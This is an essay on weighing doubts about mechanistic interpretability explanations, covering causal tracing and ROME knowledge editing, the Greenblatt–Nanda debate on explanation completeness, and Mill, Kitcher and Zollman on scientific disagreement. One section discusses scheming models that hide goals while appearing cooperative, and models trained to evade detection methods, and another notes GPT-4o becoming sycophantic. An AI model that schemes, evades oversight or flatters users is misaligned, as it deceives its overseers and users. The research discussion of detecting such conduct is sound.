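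| One discriminating test that favours the accepted explanation | 0.988 | 0.012 |

A single test can therefore cancel a lead of 9 to 1. It can also strengthen the support for the accepted explanation, so that explanation's defenders have a reason to want the test too.

The 0.9 is a judgement, and it's probably too high if people based it on how many colleagues agree. Agreement is stronger evidence when those colleagues have tried to disprove the explanation in different ways and failed.

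### When a test pays for itself

Let p be the probability that the doubt is right, d the probability that the test detects the error if there is one, L the loss from relying on the error, and C the cost of the test. On average the test saves p × d × L, so it pays if

L > C ÷ (p × d)

If a doubt has a 10% chance of being right (p = 0.1) and the test would catch 90% of such errors (d = 0.9), a one-week experiment is worth running when the error would otherwise waste more than about 11 weeks of work. If the doubt has only a 1% chance of being right, the threshold rises to about 111 weeks. If the chance is 10% but the test would miss half of all errors, the threshold is 20 weeks.

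This rule ignores false alarms. The test in the table favours the rival 10% of the time even when the accepted explanation is true. Since that explanation is true 90% of the time, false alarms occur in 9% of cases, exactly as often as correct detections. If abandoning a correct explanation costs F, the test pays only if

L > 11.1C + F

One remedy is to run a second, independent test before giving up the explanation. It will be necessary only 18% of the time, so the average cost rises to just 1.18C. False alarms fall from 9% of cases to 0.9%, while correct detections fall only from 9% to 8.1%. The condition becomes

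L > 14.6C + 0.11F

which is easier to meet whenever a false alarm costs more than about four times as much as a test.

The rule also assumes that finding the error prevents the whole loss. If nobody would act differently after seeing the result, the test has no practical value, though it may still have scientific value. And p is a guess, but the rule at least lets people see when that guess is what they disagree about. If the loss is 20 times the resources the test needs, someone who gives the doubt a 20% chance of being right will want the test, and someone who gives it 2% won't.

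### Editing a fact

The size of L depends on what people use an explanation for. A wrong explanation often does little harm when researchers are editing a model's knowledge, because they can check directly whether an edit worked.

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in 2022 to find where a language model stores a fact. When the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and a few adjacent layers, and measures how much of the probability comes back. On average, early and middle MLP layers had the largest effects, so they built an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one such layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm what causal tracing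 had found.

But ROME would also have worked at that layer if one could edit facts almost anywhere. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact's location determines where to edit it. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew, each at nine different layers. If location matters, an edit should work better when tracing finds more of the fact at the edited layer. The correlation was close to zero at most layers, and −0.13 at the layer ROME normally edits. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

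Those two figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer to the noisy prompt, which is almost what tracing measures.

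They concluded that finding where a model carries a fact and choosing where to edit it are different problems. Tracing may identify the right location and still not show where to intervene, because an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. So the localisation claim has not been refuted, but successful editing is not good evidence for it.

Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models confirmed the weak link. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing can place the same fact in different layers when the wording changes. Tracing put "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in".

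By contrast, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between tracing and editing success of 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. These figures compare whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared different facts at the same layer. Even the 0.98 doesn't contradict their result, because tracing could identify a layer that works well on average without showing which facts should be edited at a different layer.

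*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that editing the layers chosen by tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of five measures. The margin was less than half a percentage point on three of those four, and editing the last three layers is not a strong baseline. Some new methods still rely on tracing, including *Moir* (2026) and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses it to spread an edit over several groups of layers. A developer who is unsure can try editing at several layers and keep whichever works best, without first working out where the fact is stored.

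### How much must a safety explanation explain?

Checking the outcome directly is much harder when an explanation is the reason for believing that a model is safe. If an explanation is right about 99.99% of inputs and the model receives ten million requests a day, the explanation will be wrong about 1,000 requests a day. These errors may not matter on ordinary requests, but people who want to misuse a model will look for inputs on which it behaves unexpectedly, and those inputs barely affect an average score. If an unsafe release would be as bad as losing several years of work, the rule above justifies a one-week test even for a doubt with a 1% chance of being right.

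In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated how good an explanation would have to be for this purpose. Buck Shlegeris argued that the usual percentages make explanations of large models look better than they are. Even GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a model whose outputs are replaced by their average, so an explanation could score very highly and still leave out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2 small.

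Ryan Greenblatt wanted an explanation to recover about 99% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs. He estimated that recovering less than 98% would leave performance at the level of GPT-3.5, so the missing 2% could include any dangerous ability that GPT-4 has and GPT-3.5 lacks. He called this napkin math and said he should check the numbers.

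Neel Nanda's best example of an explanation that covers everything a component does was that an attention head in GPT-2 small lowers the scores of words the model would otherwise wrongly repeat. This explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, and a more specific version recovered 30% to 40%.

Nanda called Greenblatt's argument compelling but didn't accept the 99% figure. He thought GPT-4's advantage comes mostly from a few crucial places, so an explanation might cover those and still have a modest average. He also pointed out that ablation disturbs a model in ways unrelated to the explanation, so a correct explanation might never reach 99%. Shlegeris asked why anyone should blame clumsy ablations when the explanation might be wrong.

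An explanation may score poorly because of the ablation or because it is incomplete, and there is evidence for both. The score of the circuit for finding the right name depended heavily on which ablation was used, but the circuit was also missing parts that mattered. Greenblatt suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation. If performance then recovered, the ablation might have caused the low score, although the retrained model might also have relearned whatever the explanation left out.

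Later in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt doubted that even much better explanations could rule out scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, because the unexplained parts might contain it. He didn't expect such evidence to favour "not scheming" over "scheming" by more than 10 to 1, which would lower a 10% suspicion to about 1%. It would also be hard to check the method on models that researchers deliberately made deceptive. These might be much easier to catch than a model that developed scheming on its own, or much harder if their makers could train them against the method.

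He was more hopeful about using explanations to find evidence *of* deception. If an explanation helps someone construct an input that makes a model try to take over, anyone can check the result by running the model on that input, whatever percentage the explanation scored.

The people who replied also disagreed about the 99%. Rohin Shah wasn't convinced that an explanation has to reach 99% to be useful. He thought it was hard to reach because the models really are messy, and a circuit that good has to include a large fraction of the network. John Wentworth blamed primitive methods, and wanted researchers to keep investigating whatever an explanation leaves unexplained.

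Sam Marks gave the clearest example of when a rough explanation is enough. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "humans believe this statement", and the two agree on every example that people can label. A classifier trained on those examples might have learned either one, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't show which. But if one feature gets its input from parts of the model that deal with social reasoning, a researcher could tell them apart without a nearly complete explanation.

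### Are mechanistic explanations worth pursuing?

The debate ended without agreement, but Nanda later lowered his ambitions. A summary of his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin describes a change from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal" and presents mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. The compression would tend to lose edge cases, where risks often arise.

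They also pointed to the field's record. Researchers at DeepMind spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended shifting resources to "top-down" methods, such as representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. (Hendrycks helped to develop it.)

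Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replied to objections of this kind. He argued that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. He also listed practical results, such as better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers, which he credited to the discovery of induction heads. But he conceded that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no circuit analysis helped to fix it.

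Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, and that researchers should seek this understanding through mechanistic interpretability. Their argument gives a reason to want such explanations, but it doesn't show that anyone can get them.

The compression argument is a strong objection to the hope of explaining a whole model briefly, but a weaker one to narrower claims that people can state in a sentence and test, such as that a particular head copies a name. The edge-case argument applies to top-down methods too. A direction that seems to control honesty on the prompts researchers tried might do something else on other prompts, and adjusting it might work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Whichever approach people prefer, these arguments are a reason to devote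 more of the available effort to unusual inputs.

### Mill, Kitcher and Zollman on disagreement

Philosophers have given more general reasons for a community to keep some of its doubters. In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considers three possibilities. The unpopular opinion may be true. It may be false, in which case people who never have to answer it will forget why they believe the truth. Or, in what he thought was the most common case, each opinion is partly true, and the unpopular one supplies a part that the accepted one lacks. He believed a minority opinion deserves encouragement as well as tolerance, because it probably represents something that people are neglecting.

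The permutation networks fit the third possibility well, since the corrected account needed both teams' patterns. But Mill was thinking mainly of politics, religion and morals, and he thought mathematics was different because all the argument there is on one side. Claims about a small network can be close to mathematics in this respect, because a proof or a well-chosen intervention may settle them. Being in a minority also doesn't make a doubt about an attention head more likely to be right.

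In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), Philip Kitcher argued that a community may do best when some of its members work on a theory that they all consider less likely. Here is a simple example in that spirit. Ten researchers give the accepted explanation a 90% chance of being correct and its rival 10%. One researcher working on the correct explanation has a 50% chance of confirming it, and each additional one halves the remaining chance of failure. If all ten work on the accepted explanation, they have an 89.9% chance of confirming the correct one. If one switches to the rival, the chance rises to 94.8%, and if three switch, it reaches its maximum of 98.0%. An equal split gives 96.9%.

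But if each of the ten only wants to work on the explanation that is probably true, they will all choose the same one. Kitcher suggested that ambition can help. Someone who works on an unpopular theory shares the credit with fewer people if it succeeds. In the summary given by the lecture notes *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), fame-seeking scientists may do better as a group than pure truth-seekers.

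Ambition isn't always enough to make researchers switch, though. In the example, a researcher who stays with the majority can expect 9% of the credit for a success, and the first to leave can expect 5%, so nobody will leave. If the rival had a 20% chance, the figures would be 8% and 10%, so one researcher would switch, but it would be best for four to switch.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) examines what happens when researchers share their results, starting with the history of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it was about 30 years before others showed it was right. In Zollman's model, scientists repeatedly choose whichever of two methods looks better based on their own results and those they hear from colleagues. If everyone hears everything,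 a few unlucky results can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

A much simpler version shows the effect. Five researchers each try a new method once. The new method succeeds 60% of the time, and the old one 50%. Each researcher drops the new method if fewer than half of the results they know about are successes. If they pool their results, there is a 32% chance that all of them drop it. If they keep their results to themselves, the chance is 1%.

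Zollman found that a community can preserve useful disagreement either by limiting communication or by having members with stubborn beliefs. If it does both, the disagreement can last forever, which is also a problem. In earlier simulations, Zollman (2007) also found that the more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that limiting communication in the model helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and only a small difference between the methods. For example, if each of the five researchers tries the new method 20 times before they pool their results, the chance that they all drop it falls from 32% to about 2%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor also argued that the benefit of temporary disagreement depends much less on the model's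 settings than the benefit of limiting communication does.

For small networks, anyone can download the same weights and repeat an experiment thousands of times, so there's little reason to keep results from spreading. Zollman's worry seems more relevant to the largest models, where few teams can run the experiments and one disappointing result may discourage others from trying. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) warns that scientists who all run the same tests may miss what other tests would reveal, but also that encouraging diversity can delay agreement on a good theory. Among other things, it suggests that funders coordinate what people work on, which doesn't require anyone to be stubborn or secretive.

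### Too many doubts

The main argument against testing minority doubts is that there are too many of them. Someone can suggest in a minute that a network might work in some other way, but testing that suggestion can take months. Researchers who test a poor doubt have less time to test better ones or to explain something for the first time.

We can rank doubts by p × d × L ÷ C, the expected saving per unit of cost. Suppose two tests each cost C and detect an error 90% of the time. One doubt has a 30% chance of being right but concerns a detail, with a loss of 5C. The other has a 5% chance of being right, but the loss would be 100C. The expected savings are 1.35C and 4.5C, so the less likely doubt should come first.

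People often suspect that a circuit is missing a head or that a neuron's label is too broad. They are quite likely to be right, but usually only part of the explanation is wrong. Such a doubt deserves a test if someone relies on the detail in question, for instance to predict the model's mistakes. Otherwise it can wait. Deciding which doubts can wait takes judgement, because what looks like a detail occasionally turns out to be part of a different mechanism.

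Other doubts can't be tested at all. "The model might be doing something more complicated" is probably true of every explanation of a language model, but it doesn't imply that any particular experiment will come out differently, so it provides no P(result | rival) for Bayes' rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require mechanistic explanations to be falsifiable, and it seems fair to ask the same of objections to those explanations. A doubter doesn't need a complete rival account, only a specific prediction, such as that the explanation will fail on sentences with three names.

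### What each side should say in advance

The calculations above show that, before anyone runs a test, the doubter should say which claim she disputes, what experiment would bear on it, and what result she expects. She should also estimate how likely the test is to detect the error, and say what people would do differently if she were right. The doubt about modular addition became testable when researchers worked out which shape each account predicted. The doubt about induction heads became testable when researchers could ablate function-vector heads for comparison.

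The defender should predict the result of the same experiment and say which inputs the explanation covers. He should also say how large a deviation he would attribute to noise, and what result would make him replace the explanation's main steps rather than add to them. Otherwise, he can accommodate any result by adding an exception. Both sides should agree on how to run the ablation and what to measure, since these choices can affect a score more than the mechanism does. If possible, they should include a control network in which the disputed explanation can't be true. The modulo-53 networks were such a control for the coset explanation, but they were used only after it had passed its tests.

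In reply to Greenblatt and colleagues, Lucius Bushnaq posted a thought experiment about a model that draws animals on request. The model's first half turns the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws from those numbers. Researchers who apply a sparse autoencoder to the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" and conclude that the model draws by using these concepts. Bushnaq's rival explanation is that the features reflect which animals people ask for, and that the second half uses only the fifty numbers.

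| | Defender of the animal features | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed claim | The second half uses a separate variable for each animal | It uses fifty numbers that describe shape |
| When do the features activate? | On requests for the matching animal | The same |
| Remove the "giraffe" feature | Drawings of giraffes get worse | The same, since this also disturbs the fifty numbers |
| Set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, which never appeared in training | No proper unicorn, perhaps a horse | A unicorn |

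The first two experiments would leave the odds where they were, however often people repeated them. Only the last could change anyone's mind.

Marks described an experiment on a real model that partly addresses Bushnaq's worry. He and his collaborators trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model, then on a copy with random weights. The features from the random copy looked much worse, so good features don't come from the data alone. But both accounts in the table predict this result, since a random network has learned neither animal concepts nor the fifty numbers. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argued that language models are unlike the drawing model because they do a vast number of tasks but only about one at a time, which makes rarely active features more natural. That is a reason to give Bushnaq's account a lower starting probability for language models, but it doesn't replace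 the unicorn test.
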